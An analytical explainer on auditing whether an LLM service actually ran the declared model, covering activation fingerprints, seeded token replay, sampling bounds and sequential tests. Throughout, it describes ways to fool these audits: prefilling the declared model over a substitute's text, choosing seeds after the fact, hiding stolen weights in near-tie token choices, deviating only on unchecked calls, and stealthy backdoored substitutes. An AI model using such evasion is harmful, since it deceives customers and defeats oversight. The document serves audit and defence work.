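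A high score therefore shows that the provider and verifier did something differently, and someone has to find out what. The audit also tested only fresh queries at temperature zero, and a provider could handle those more carefully than its ordinary traffic. With a recorded seed, a verifier can check old requests at any temperature. Karvonen and colleagues call this "retroactive verification of any logged inference request" in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The bank needs this kind of check for its September reports.

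### Comparing internal states

A token does little to distinguish two versions of a model when both are nearly certain of it. The model's activations are much more informative, because 4-bit weights change them slightly even when the chosen token stays the same. If the provider records some activations during generation, a verifier can recompute them by prefill and compare.

The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for each token, and storing them all would take 8,192 bytes per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about a thousandfold. Every 32 tokens, it keeps the 128 largest activations and their positions in the list. Large values are the best choice because rounding differences affect them least.

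TOPLOC then stores each set as a polynomial. For example, the points (3, 5) and (7, 13) lie on the line y = 2x − 1, so the numbers 2 and −1 are enough to recover the value at either position. Similarly, 128 coefficients describe a curve through 128 points. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding, and the resulting record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

The verifier recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. TOPLOC rejects the output if more than 38 do, or if the finer digits differ too much on average. Honest runs produced at most 28 exponent differences across several combinations of GPUs and attention software. When one model wrote the text and the verifier ran another, there were at least 125. TOPLOC also caught hidden changes to the prompt, including a short added instruction to praise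 tacos, which changed at least 67 of the values. A bank could use this to detect an undeclared system prompt as well as an undeclared model.

Small changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect light fine-tuning to be hard to detect too. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, is more sensitive. The provider and verifier use a shared random matrix to compress each token's activations to a few numbers, such as eight. They then measure the distance between their results. This compression roughly preserves distances, so different activations usually remain different. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997. The method also needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

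#### Matching states do not show who wrote the text

Neither method shows that A chose the tokens. A provider could let the cheaper model B write the report, then run A over the finished text in a single prefill pass and record the activations. The verifier would find a perfect match because the activations did come from A, even though B wrote the report. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

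Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to run A, and so would use the compute it wanted to save. But prefill is faster than generation, which weakens this argument. If generating a token with A takes 1 unit of compute, processing it by prefill takes 0.25 and generating it with B takes 0.1, the dishonest provider uses 0.35 units and saves about two thirds. An attacker who wants B's answers for some other reason may not care how much compute this takes.

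The remedy is to check the tokens as well. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on a network of untrusted machines, describes the same attack and has its verifiers compare the output with the tokens the declared model predicts. Token-DiFR does this for random sampling too, since A would often have chosen different tokens from B's under the recorded seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods when the stakes are high.

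### What the seed leaves to a dishonest server

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that with a shared seed, rounding allowed more than one token at only about 2 percent of positions. In a 1,000-token report, the server could choose the token at about 20 positions, usually from two or three options.

Rinberg and colleagues considered a compromised server that leaks a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that verification would limit hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of what the text could otherwise carry, making such a leak more than 200 times slower. This upper limit holds for any way of hiding the information, provided the logs are trustworthy, nobody has compromised the verifier, and the attacker can't predict which outputs the verifier will check.

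The same restriction helps the bank, because those few positions are the only places where a provider can influence a report without leaving a gap for the verifier to find. The choice at one of them could still matter if A were nearly tied there between "breach" and "no breach".

The restriction disappears if the provider can pick the seed afterwards. It could generate the report with a hundred seeds, keep the version it likes best and record its seed, and every token would pass. The customer should therefore choose the seed, or the provider should commit to it before seeing the prompt.

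### Who can supply weights, seeds and tokens

Token-DiFR requires A's weights, the seed (except at temperature zero), the sampling method and the exact input and output tokens. A text log is not always enough to recover the tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example in which a model generates "HAVING" as H and AVING, but tokenizing the stored text again produces HAV and ING. The verifier would then be testing tokens that the model never generated.

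This problem is worse with agents because the serving software turns a tool call into a structured object and later back into text for the next prompt, which can change the spacing or even correct a mistake in the model's output. LMSYS (2026) describes loops in which reapplying the chat template erases the model's reasoning from an earlier turn. In such cases x₃ no longer contains the original tokens of the first two calls, so the verifier has to check each call separately.

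The solution is to record token IDs, the numbers the model uses to identify its tokens. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them for both the prompt and the answer. The prompt IDs also show what the chat template added, which would have helped in the audit of Cerebras and DeepInfra. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own vLLM server can therefore provide everything the verifier needs, and vLLM's sampling code is public.

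Some hosting companies provide most of what this comparison needs. Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion* describes an API for open-weight models that accepts a seed and can return token IDs for the prompt and answer, the model's raw output, and a list of the tokens that passed the sampling filters. It does not specify how the service turns the seed into noise, and the same seed gives different draws in different software. Unless the company discloses its method, an outside verifier would have to use cross-entropy or stay at temperature zero.

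Speculative decoding is a further obstacle. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The final text still follows the large model's probabilities, but the random draws differ from those in ordinary sampling. Karvonen and colleagues sketch, but have not tested, a way to verify one version of speculative decoding. It requires the server to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token at the end. The Fireworks reference lists acceptance rates for dedicated deployments, but not this record for each token.

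EigenAI avoids most of these difficulties because its outputs repeat exactly. Alves and colleagues describe an audit in which the verifier only has to rerun the request and compare a hash of the output with the one in a signed receipt.

Closed models lack nearly all of this. OpenAI's public API returns the probabilities of tokens but not their IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, a system for training agents. Anthropic's API has no seed parameter, as tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint Not a Contract* (2026) notes. Even if both companies added these features, the bank could not compute A's logits without the weights. The companies could use Token-DiFR to check their own servers, and so could an auditor to whom they gave the weights.

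*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit a closed model without the provider handing over its weights. The provider publishes a hash of the weights, records the logits as it generates each answer and returns a commitment to those logits. An auditor sends queries that look like a normal customer's, then reveals its identity and demands a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answers. For the largest open models, this requires storing only about a kilobyte per token. But the provider has to build the system, and the audit covers only the auditor's own queries, so it could not determine what produced a report in September.

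If the bank's agent uses an open-weight model, the firm should start logging seeds and token IDs before any dispute, because nobody can reliably reconstruct either from the text afterwards.

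## What a number of passed checks proves

Suppose the bank's verifier picks 50 of the compliance agent's model calls at random, replays them, and all 50 pass. The agent has made thousands of other calls that nobody replayed. With the Bounded Divergence Theorem, Zhou turns a run of passes into a limit on how many of the other interactions would have failed. (Each model call counts as one interaction here.)

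### From passes to a bound

Let p be the share of all interactions that would fail a replay. A randomly chosen interaction passes with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen interactions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20 percent, 50 checks would all pass about once in 70,000 audits. If p were 1 percent, they would all pass in 61 percent of audits. Fifty passes therefore practically rule out a failure rate of 20 percent but are hardly evidence against a rate of 1 percent.

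The verifier has to draw a line between these two cases. The significance level α is the chance of error that the verifier accepts, and ε is the value of p at which n passes in a row would happen with exactly that probability:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = α, so ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

If p were above ε, the probability of passing all n checks would be less than α. This ε is the standard Clopper–Pearson upper bound for a sample without failures. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so ε ≈ ln(1/α)/n, or about 4.6/n at α = 0.01.

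| Checks passed (n) | Bound ε at α = 0.01 | Approximation 4.6/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Zhou's table gives 8.9 percent for 50 checks, which is a small error. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 459 checks, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 4,603. Lowering α, the chance of error, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes only 50 percent more checks, because n depends on the logarithm of α.

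The threshold θ doesn't appear in the formula. Zhou counts this as a strength because the result holds for any distribution of similarity scores. But it also means the formula doesn't account for how good the comparison is. A verifier who set θ at zero would pass every replay and get the same 8.8 percent.

### Failing, substituted and honest

The theorem limits the share of interactions that would fail the comparison. The bank wants to know the share that model B produced, which can be larger. If B handles a share s of the interactions and its output passes with probability q, then

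p = s(1 − q)

as long as model A's own outputs always pass. With q = 0.02, Zhou's estimate for an unrelated model, 50 passes limit s to about 9 percent. If B is a 4-bit copy of A whose outputs pass 90 percent of the time, the same 50 passes only limit s to 88 percent.

*IMMACULATE* has a starker example, in which a server cheats on 10 percent of requests and each check catches only 1 percent of the cheating. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it even once. (*IMMACULATE* uses cryptographic proofs where Zhou uses text, but the arithmetic is the same.)

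Zhou also calculates qⁿ, the chance that an agent running B all the time would pass every check. With q = 0.02 and ten checks, this is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Even if q is 0.29, as one reading of Zhou's published scores would suggest, it is only about 4 in a million. But an operator that uses B for 5 percent of its calls passes all ten checks about 60 percent of the time, however poorly B imitates A. So qⁿ is the right quantity when the operator replaces A completely, and ε when it uses B more selectively.

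The probability that the firm is honest also depends on how likely the bank thought dishonesty was before the checks, so neither number is that probability. Suppose a dishonest firm uses B for 5 percent of interactions, B always fails the check and A always passes. The dishonest firm then passes all 50 checks 7.7 percent of the time. If the bank initially thought that one firm in ten like this was dishonest, 50 passes reduce the probability of dishonesty from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. If it thought one in two was, the same 50 passes reduce the probability from 50 percent to 7 percent. The "99 percent confidence" in Zhou's table therefore shouldn't be read as 99 percent confidence that the operator is honest.

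### Do the checked interactions stand for the rest?

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which requires independent draws. This is easy to get wrong with agents because one session contains many model calls. Suppose the verifier checks five calls from each of ten sessions, and the firm chooses between A and B once per session. The five calls from a session pass or fail more or less together, so the verifier effectively has ten draws instead of 50, and the bound rises from 8.8 percent to 37 percent. Drawing one call from each of 50 sessions avoids the problem without adding checks.

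The sample must also come from the traffic the bank cares about. Zhou suggests a periodic audit using 50 prompts per skill (one of the agent's tools or tasks). If somebody wrote those prompts for the audit, the bound applies to prompts like them, which the compliance agent's real traffic may not resemble at all. Sampling from the log is better, but it can miss rare cases. If reports on restricted shares make up 1 percent of the log, a random sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. A verifier who cares most about those reports should sample them separately and state a separate bound.

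Zhou's proof assumes that the substitute is one fixed model. An audit of past records doesn't need this assumption. If the log is complete and the verifier samples it at random, p is the share of logged interactions that would fail, regardless of how many substitutes the firm used or when it used them. Predictions do need the assumption, because they extend a result to a period the verifier hasn't sampled. Fifty passes on September's records limit how large p could plausibly have been in September, but that limit applies to October only if the firm keeps behaving the same way.

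Repeating an audit until it passes invalidates the guarantee. A firm with a failure rate of 8.8 percent has a 1 percent chance of passing a 50-check audit. If it can commission 20 audits and show the bank only the best one, that chance rises to 18 percent. The bank should therefore choose the sample itself or insist on seeing every audit. Watching a single audit as it runs does no harm, because the first failure ends the run of passes.

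Missing records have a similar effect. If the firm can't produce the text for five of the 50 sampled calls and the other 45 pass, a bound based on those 45 covers only the calls whose text the firm can produce. Counting the five as failures is safer, and the full Clopper–Pearson formula, which allows for failures, then gives a limit of about 24 percent.

#### Small numbers of bad records

When only a few records are false, counting them is easier than working with shares. If b of M records are false and the verifier checks n different ones, the chance of missing every false record is C(M − b, n) / C(M, n), where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. If ten of 2,000 records are false, checking 200 has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, checking 200 has a 10 percent chance of finding it, and the verifier must check 1,980 to raise that chance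 to 99 percent.

Other kinds of spot check have the same limitation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves randomly chosen pieces of a model's computation. In its largest test, the system sampled three of 161 candidate pieces, which would find a single false piece 1.9 percent of the time. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) does the same calculation for compressed weight files. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of weights, and finding a change to 100 of them with 95 percent probability takes around 810,000 random checks. The fewer blocks are altered, the more checks are needed, and finding a single altered block with that probability means checking nearly the whole file.

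### Fifty checks on each of twenty skills

Zhou recommends 50 prompts per skill, so an agent with 20 skills needs 1,000 checks. What these checks prove depends on how the verifier reports the results.

Suppose the verifier reports on each skill separately and gives an 8.8 percent bound to every skill that passes its 50 checks. Each of these statements has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and there are 20 chances to go wrong. If every skill had a failure rate of just over 8.8 percent, at least one would pass anyway in 18 percent of audits. To keep the overall risk at 1 percent, the verifier can allow each skill a twentieth of it:

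ε = 1 − (0.01/20)^(1/50) ≈ 14 percent

Bringing each bound back to 8.8 percent this way takes about 83 checks per skill.

Zhou doesn't mention one exception. If the verifier decides in advance to certify the agent only when all 1,000 checks pass, and otherwise to certify nothing, then the 8.8 percent limit on the failure rate holds for every skill at once. The certificate can be wrong only if at least one skill with a higher failure rate passes all 50 of its checks, and the chance of that is at most 1 percent. This stricter rule is harder on honest operators, because they lose the whole certificate if even one of the 1,000 replays fails by chance.

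If the skills get equal weight, the 1,000 passes also give a much tighter bound on the average failure rate, 0.46 percent. One skill could still fail 8 percent of the time without pushing the average above that bound. A yearly average can hide a bad month in the same way. Fifty checks a month for a year limit the year's average failure rate to about 0.8 percent, but a bank that wants to know the rate for September can use only the 50 checks from that month.

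### When honest replays fail

The argument so far assumes that a failed replay means a substitute model. In practice, A often fails to reproduce its own text, which makes the theorem much less useful. Passing 50 checks in a row would still justify the bound, but an honest agent would often fail to do so. At the 41 percent false-alarm rate implied by Zhou's CharMatch data, it would succeed about 4 times in a trillion. Even at a 2 percent rate, it would succeed only 36 percent of the time.

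The verifier therefore has to count failures and ask whether there are more than A alone would produce. Let p₀ be A's failure rate, measured by replaying A against itself. In n checks, an honest firm has np₀ failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). If the verifier accepts a 1 percent risk of accusing an honest firm, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above that average.

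A firm that uses B for a share s of its interactions fails at a higher rate:

p₁ = (1 − s)p₀ + s(1 − q)

To catch this firm 95 percent of the time, its expected number of failures has to lie above the cut-off by 1.64 of its own standard deviations. Solving for n gives

n ≈ [(2.33√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.64√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The denominator equals s(1 − p₀ − q), or s times Youden's J, which is the honest pass rate minus the substitute's. The table assumes the best case, in which B's output always fails. In the column with no honest failures, a single failure is enough to flag the firm.

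| Share of interactions using B | No honest failures | 2% honest failures | 41% honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 76 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 59 | 230 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,800 | 110,000 |

A share five times smaller takes about five times as many checks in the first column and 25 times as many in the last. When honest failures are common, the verifier must detect a small excess over random variation, which shrinks only as 1/√n. The number of checks therefore grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, a difference that Zhou's claim about the value of a larger n leaves out.

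The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of checks needed when failures are rare. Where the table gives 230 checks, an exact calculation gives about 260, with 12 or more failures as the signal. An honest firm would average about five failures in that many checks.

#### A better cut-off for many checks

Real substitutes sometimes pass, which increases the number of checks needed. For CharMatch, Zhou's J of 0.572 and a false-alarm rate of 41 percent imply about 4,700 checks for a 5 percent share. Zhou's numbers can also be read as a 14 percent false-alarm rate with the substitute passing 29 percent of the time, which would require about 2,500 checks.

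Both figures use the θ that gives the highest J, which is usually the wrong choice for an audit with many checks. Maximizing J gives false alarms and misses equal weight on a single output. Over many outputs, honest failures add noise to every check, while a missed substitute still leaves other chances to detect the substitution. Suppose a lower θ cut honest failures to 1 percent and let 60 percent of B's outputs through. J would fall to 0.39, but the number of checks needed would also fall, to about 680. Whether such a θ exists depends on the model, and for one as erratic as Kimi K2.5 it probably doesn't.

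The verifier also has to know the honest failure rate, p₀, quite precisely. In the 4,400-check case, the verifier is looking for a rise from 41 to 44 percent. If A's real failure rate on the bank's prompts is 44 percent and the verifier believes it is 41, an honest firm will look guilty, and more checks will make the verifier more confident in that wrong conclusion. If the verifier estimates p₀ from a fresh sample of the same size, each of the two samples needs roughly twice as many checks.

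#### Two audits that count

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS that uses this kind of count. The auditor asks a service for random numbers or strings, because models have characteristic biases when generating them, and counts the answers that look untypical of the declared model. Before querying the service, the auditor measures how often the declared model and its likely substitutes give such answers, and uses those rates to set the number of queries. Setting the number in advance prevents the auditor from continuing until a suspicious result appears.

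IRIS also estimates how much traffic the substitute handles. If f is the observed failure rate, the formula for p₁ turned around gives

s = (f − p₀) / (1 − q − p₀)

If the declared model fails 2 percent of checks (p₀), the substitute fails all of them, and 7 percent of checks fail overall, then the substitute's share s is about 5 percent. In tests on commercial models, counting only pairs that calibration had found distinguishable, IRIS detected a 30 percent share 85 percent of the time on average, with 1.7 percent false accusations. Its estimate of the share was accurate to within 4 percentage points when the substitute was known in advance.

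*API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit for open-weight models that works with ordinary prompts. The auditor uses A to compute how improbable each answer is compared with A's typical answers, then counts the answers that are more than three standard deviations from typical. Honest answers rarely fall that far out, so this is an example of a strict cut-off that keeps p₀ small. Before counting, the auditor adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch to account for any undeclared sampling settings. The permitted count is the highest that any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

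With 200 requests, the audit wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. Its detection rate varied widely with the substitute model. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 10 percent of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, the audit almost always detected the substitution. When the older Qwen3.6-27B answered the same share, with answers of at most 30 tokens, the audit detected it 33 percent of the time with 200 requests and 62 percent with 400.

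With longer answers, it caught the older model 69 percent of the time when the answers came from one host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with the requests doubled to 400. Presumably the platform's answers stayed within the range that the legitimate configurations allowed, in which case no number of checks would be enough. Adapted versions of the rank-based and maximum mean discrepancy tests, calibrated on the same range of configurations, detected none of the main 10 percent substitutions they were tried on.

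### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The counting test fixes n in advance. A verifier who monitors a firm all year would rather look at the results after every check and raise the alarm once there is enough evidence. Using the counting test this way is a mistake because each look is another chance to flag an honest firm by bad luck, and with no end date the test will almost certainly flag it eventually.

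Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with an e-process, which works like a bettor's running capital. The verifier starts with 1 unit and bets against the firm's honesty at odds that would be fair, or slightly unfavourable, if the firm were honest. After each check the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(A − p₀)

where A is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is the size of the bet, which the verifier has to choose before seeing the result.

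With an honest failure rate of 2 percent and λ = 4.08, the best bet if the real rate is 10 percent, a failure multiplies the capital by 5 and a pass multiplies it by about 0.918. For an honest firm, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to 1 percent. So the verifier can look as often as it likes, stop when it likes, and accuse the firm if the capital reaches 100.

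Five failures in the first 50 checks would bring the capital to about 68, and six would bring it to about 370. If the real failure rate is 10 percent, the alarm comes after roughly 60 checks on average. A test with a fixed number of checks would need about 105 to have a 95 percent chance of detection. The sequential audit has no fixed end, however, and can by chance run much longer.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replay responses with a known seed to catch a server that hides stolen weights in its word choices. Counting responses with a wrong token would hardly work, because 41 to 87 percent of honest responses had at least one, depending on the model. (The lower figure is unrelated to Zhou's 41 percent.) They therefore define seven events, from "any wrong token" to "a wrong token where the right one was far ahead", run a separate bet on each, and average the capital.

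The method allows for uncertainty about p₀ by betting against an upper limit for it, calculated from 125 honest responses. If an event never occurs in those 125, the limit is still about 5.6 percent, which comes from the formula in Zhou's theorem, used here for a different purpose. In 1,000 simulated sequences per model, the method always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no alarm on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed and made changes only at near ties often went undetected for all 250 responses, especially on the two mixture-of-experts models.

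Such a process can use any yes-or-no check, including a CharMatch comparison of reports, if the verifier can calibrate the check's honest failure rate. The guarantee also requires the prompts, model, hardware and software to stay as they were during calibration. An update to the serving software could raise the honest failure rate and cause a false alarm, so the verifier would have to recalibrate. The guarantee limits only false accusations, so a year without an alarm doesn't prove that nobody cheated.

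### Checking part of an output

A verifier can also save work inside each interaction by checking only part of the text. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, cut an output into k segments. Each verifier picks r of them at random, gives the model the prompt and everything before the chosen segment, and regenerates only that segment. If f segments are false and v verifiers choose independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

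1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^v

Suppose two of 20 segments are false. If five verifiers each check one segment at random, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them finds a false segment. With ten verifiers the chance is 65 percent, and if those ten check two segments each, it is 89 percent.

Chong and colleagues timed this check with Llama 3 on one GPU. Generating a 792-token answer took 32 seconds, and regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds, about a twelfth as long. Regenerating the last 200 tokens was three times faster than generating the whole answer, and regenerating the last 400 was 1.6 times faster. The method needs exact repeatability, and a check on a different type of GPU failed even though the output was genuine.

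Checking segments is a good way to catch wholesale replacement with little computation, since any segment of a report by model B will probably reveal it, but a single altered sentence is easy to miss. Suppose the firm alters one segment in 20, in 5 percent of its reports. A verifier who checks one random segment in each of 50 reports has a 12 percent chance of catching at least one alteration. Checking all 50 reports in full would raise that chance to 92 percent.

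A verifier who has A's weights can use prefill to check the whole report quickly. Regenerating the 792-token answer in 50-token pieces would take 16 pieces and about 41 seconds, which is longer than it took to write originally. One prefill pass, at three to five times the speed of generation, would cover every token in roughly 6 to 11 seconds. Checking only segments would then be useful mainly to a verifier who needs a very quick check.

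### What the checks cost

Replaying a closed model through its API costs about as much as the original call, because the provider charges again for the prompt and the answer. If one of the compliance agent's calls costs four cents, the 459 checks for a 1 percent bound cost about $18. If 41 percent of honest calls fail the check, detecting a 5 percent share costs about $176, and detecting a 1 percent share costs about $4,400. A bank could easily afford any of these sums, though the last could exceed the cost of the traffic being audited.

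Local scoring is also cheap. A 200-request audit with *API-TAIL* cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The larger expense is likely to be paying people to collect the records, keep the calibration up to date and find out why a replay failed.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of failing interactions to be detected, not on the volume of traffic, so verification adds little to a large operator's bill. Running 459 replays a month adds less than half a percent for an agent with 100,000 monthly interactions, but 46 percent for one with 1,000. Zhou suggests 50 checks per audit cycle for ordinary business use and more than 200 for agents in finance or medicine, without saying how long a cycle is. With 50 passed checks a month, the bank would learn that at most 8.8 percent of that month's interactions would have failed. That limit seems loose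 for an agent that reports breaches of trading rules.

In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025) instead set the number of checks as a fixed share of the tasks. Repeating 5 percent of the tasks takes about 5 percent of the original computation, however many tasks there are. They call this share the "confidence level", which is easy to misunderstand. At a level of 0.05, the verifier has a 5 percent chance of catching any one false output, but a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 false outputs. A buyer might read "50 percent confidence" as an even chance of detecting any cheating at all, although the scheme would be almost certain to detect widespread cheating.

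### Does full verification double the work?

Zhou goes further than costing a sample and argues that checking everything has an unavoidable price. The "Agent Governance Trilemma" holds that an agent can't have the greatest capability, performance and security all at once. Performance here means the share of computing that does useful work:

P = W_task / (W_task + W_verify)

Zhou argues that if the agent's tools can run arbitrary programs and everything must be verified, the only general method is to run the computation again. W_verify is then at least as large as W_task, and P is at most one half.

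The figure of one half is right for Zhou's own ReplayVerify, which generates a second answer from scratch, but it doesn't hold in general, because a verifier who already has the recorded answer doesn't need to generate another. For such a verifier, P rises to between 75 and 83 percent when measured in GPU time at the prefill speeds that Karvonen and colleagues give. The number of operations is still the same, as Zhou could point out, but operators pay for GPU time. The gain depends on having A's weights, and one half is still about right for calls with a long prompt and a short answer.

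Zhou also argues in the proof sketch that no shortcut exists for an arbitrary model, because its function may be incompressible. The argument compares the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, with the computation needed to run it. But the weights fix the program's length, while the computation grows with every token. Cryptographic proofs of computation also give the verifier a known shortcut. The verifier's work grows much more slowly than the computation itself, as *IMMACULATE* notes, although producing the proof takes far more computation than the original run. So the total computation may well more than double, but the bank's share of it can be tiny.

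It is also doubtful that limiting an agent's tools makes it easier to verify. A replay takes the tool results from the record and repeats only the model calls, each of which is a finite computation. It therefore takes the same amount of computation whether the agent can run arbitrary code or only look up share prices. For limited tools, Zhou proposes preparing a table of all valid inputs and outputs, so that verification would need almost no computation. But a search box that accepts 100 letters and spaces has about 10¹⁴³ possible inputs, and even a complete table of its answers wouldn't show which model wrote the query.

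Zhou calls the trilemma an informal observation in one place and a proved result in another, and hopes for a rigorous proof later. The part that holds up best, and the least surprising, is that a verifier who does less than the full amount of checking leaves some interactions unchecked, and Zhou notes that an adversary can always deviate on those.

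## Providers and operators that deviate selectively

An operator that chooses when to deviate can take advantage of the interactions nobody checks. It might run model A for nearly all of the bank's reports and a different model for the few that matter to it. Cankaya designs for this kind of opponent, a "covert adversary" that exploits any gap in the monitoring and complies only where detection is likely.

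### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou argues that such an adversary can't win. If the substitute behaves like A on almost every input, it can do damage on only the small share of requests that the theorem allows. If it behaves differently more often, replays will catch it, with a probability that rises with n. The argument needs four premises:

1. The operator treats checked and unchecked interactions alike.
2. An output that differs from A's in a way that matters fails the comparison.
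3. Somebody acts on a failure.
4. The harm is proportional to the share of outputs that differ.

Whether a harmful difference is caught depends on how the verifier compares outputs. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 5's answers to a public set of questions. The verifier reran each question five times and accepted the recorded answer if its median distance in meaning from the reruns was within a threshold. On held-out questions, this method accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question. More reruns didn't help, because they only measure the distance more precisely, and the fabrications were close enough to pass. A separate threshold for each answer caught 19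 of the 29 without rejecting any honest answers. Comparing tokens under a known seed leaves much less room for fabrication, but it requires A's weights.

The premise about harm is the weakest, because Zhou treats the theorem's limit on how many outputs could differ as a limit on the attack's impact. One report that wrongly clears an insider's trade could easily do the bank more damage than a thousand badly worded ones.

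### The backdoor experiment

Zhou also tested whether replay can detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on certain inputs. The experiment used fine-tuning to put backdoors into three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). It covered three kinds of backdoor, four ways of choosing prompts and budgets of 10 to 200 replays. The detection rate was at least 90 percent in each of 357 configurations and averaged about 99 percent. The original and altered models' outputs had an average CharMatch of 0.057, well below the threshold of 0.146. Zhou concludes that an effective backdoor unavoidably also changes a model's ordinary outputs.

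Zhou doesn't define detection. If one failed replay counted as detection, the detection rate should rise with the number of replays, but it was 99.1 percent at 10 replays, 100 percent at 25 and 99.1 percent at 200. These results fit better if the rate is the share of individual replays that failed, in which case the minimum of 90 percent could be nine failures out of ten. The number of configurations is also unclear, since the factors Zhou lists give only 180 combinations.

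Zhou also does not report a false-alarm rate for this experiment. If an unaltered model failed 14 percent of its own replays, the lower of the two rates that Zhou's nine-model study could imply, it would fail at least one of ten replays 78 percent of the time. A detector that raised an alarm after a single failure would then be nearly useless. The real rate may have been close to zero, since an open model usually gives the same output when rerun on an unchanged machine, but the detection figures are hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

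The altered models also seem easy to detect. Their average similarity to the originals was only half the 0.114 that Zhou measured between different providers' models, although the prompts may account for part of the gap. Someone trying to avoid detection would want a substitute closer to the original. Zhou concedes that stealthier substitutes may be possible and leaves open the limits of detecting them.

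Evidence from November 2026 suggests that an altered model can behave quite similarly to the original. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a coding agent's behaviour shifted when its provider changed the model or its settings. Three changes that an honest provider might make to Qwen3.5-27B's settings, such as switching off its reasoning, had median effects of 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units. Three altered versions of the model shifted behaviour by only 1.7 to 3.1 units. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest settings therefore detected none of the altered versions.

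CertClaim does much better. It compares the service with each permitted setting separately and rejects the claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence. It separated quantized, fine-tuned and unrelated substitutes from the declared models almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998. The AUC was lower, at 0.877, for blends of the declared model with a close relative, some of which changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted settings did.

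### One harmful action among 10,000

Suppose the compliance agent's log contains 10,000 interactions, and in one of them an altered model cleared a trade that A would have flagged. A verifier who replays 500 at random has a 5 percent chance of including that one. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes 9,500 replays. If all 500 pass, the theorem correctly limits the failure rate to 0.9 percent, but that still allows about 92 failures in the log, and the replays probably missed the one trade the bank cared about.

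The verifier may miss the harmful interaction even after sampling it. If 2 percent of honest replays fail, 500 replays will produce about ten failures, and an eleventh won't stand out in a count. Somebody has to read the original and replayed outputs for each failure and decide whether the difference matters.

Sampling works better against an operator who has to deviate repeatedly. With 500 replays a month and one harmful action a month, the verifier has a 46 percent chance of drawing at least one harmful action within a year. If the operator needs only one harmful action, the chance of drawing it is 5 percent.

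To change these odds substantially, the verifier has to replay everything or always replay the consequential actions. Replaying everything may be feasible for a verifier who has A's weights and can use prefill. Otherwise, the verifier can use the same 500 replays to cover every consequential interaction first. If 300 of the 10,000 interactions are consequential, 200 replays remain for a random sample of the rest. The table compares this with a uniform sample, assuming that every replay passes and using α = 1 percent for each limit.

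| | 500 drawn from the whole log | All 300 consequential, 200 others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of checking a given consequential action | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of checking any other given action | 5% | 2.1% |
| Limit on failures among consequential actions | about 26% | none failed |
| Limit on failures in the whole log | 0.9% | 2.2% |

The uniform sample gives a tighter limit for the log as a whole, but it includes only about 15 of the consequential actions, too few to reveal much about them. The weighted sample shows with no statistical uncertainty that every consequential output passed, but it gives a looser limit for everything else. A bank should prefer the uniform sample if it is worried that the firm is using a cheaper model to save money, and the weighted sample if it is worried about a single false clearance.

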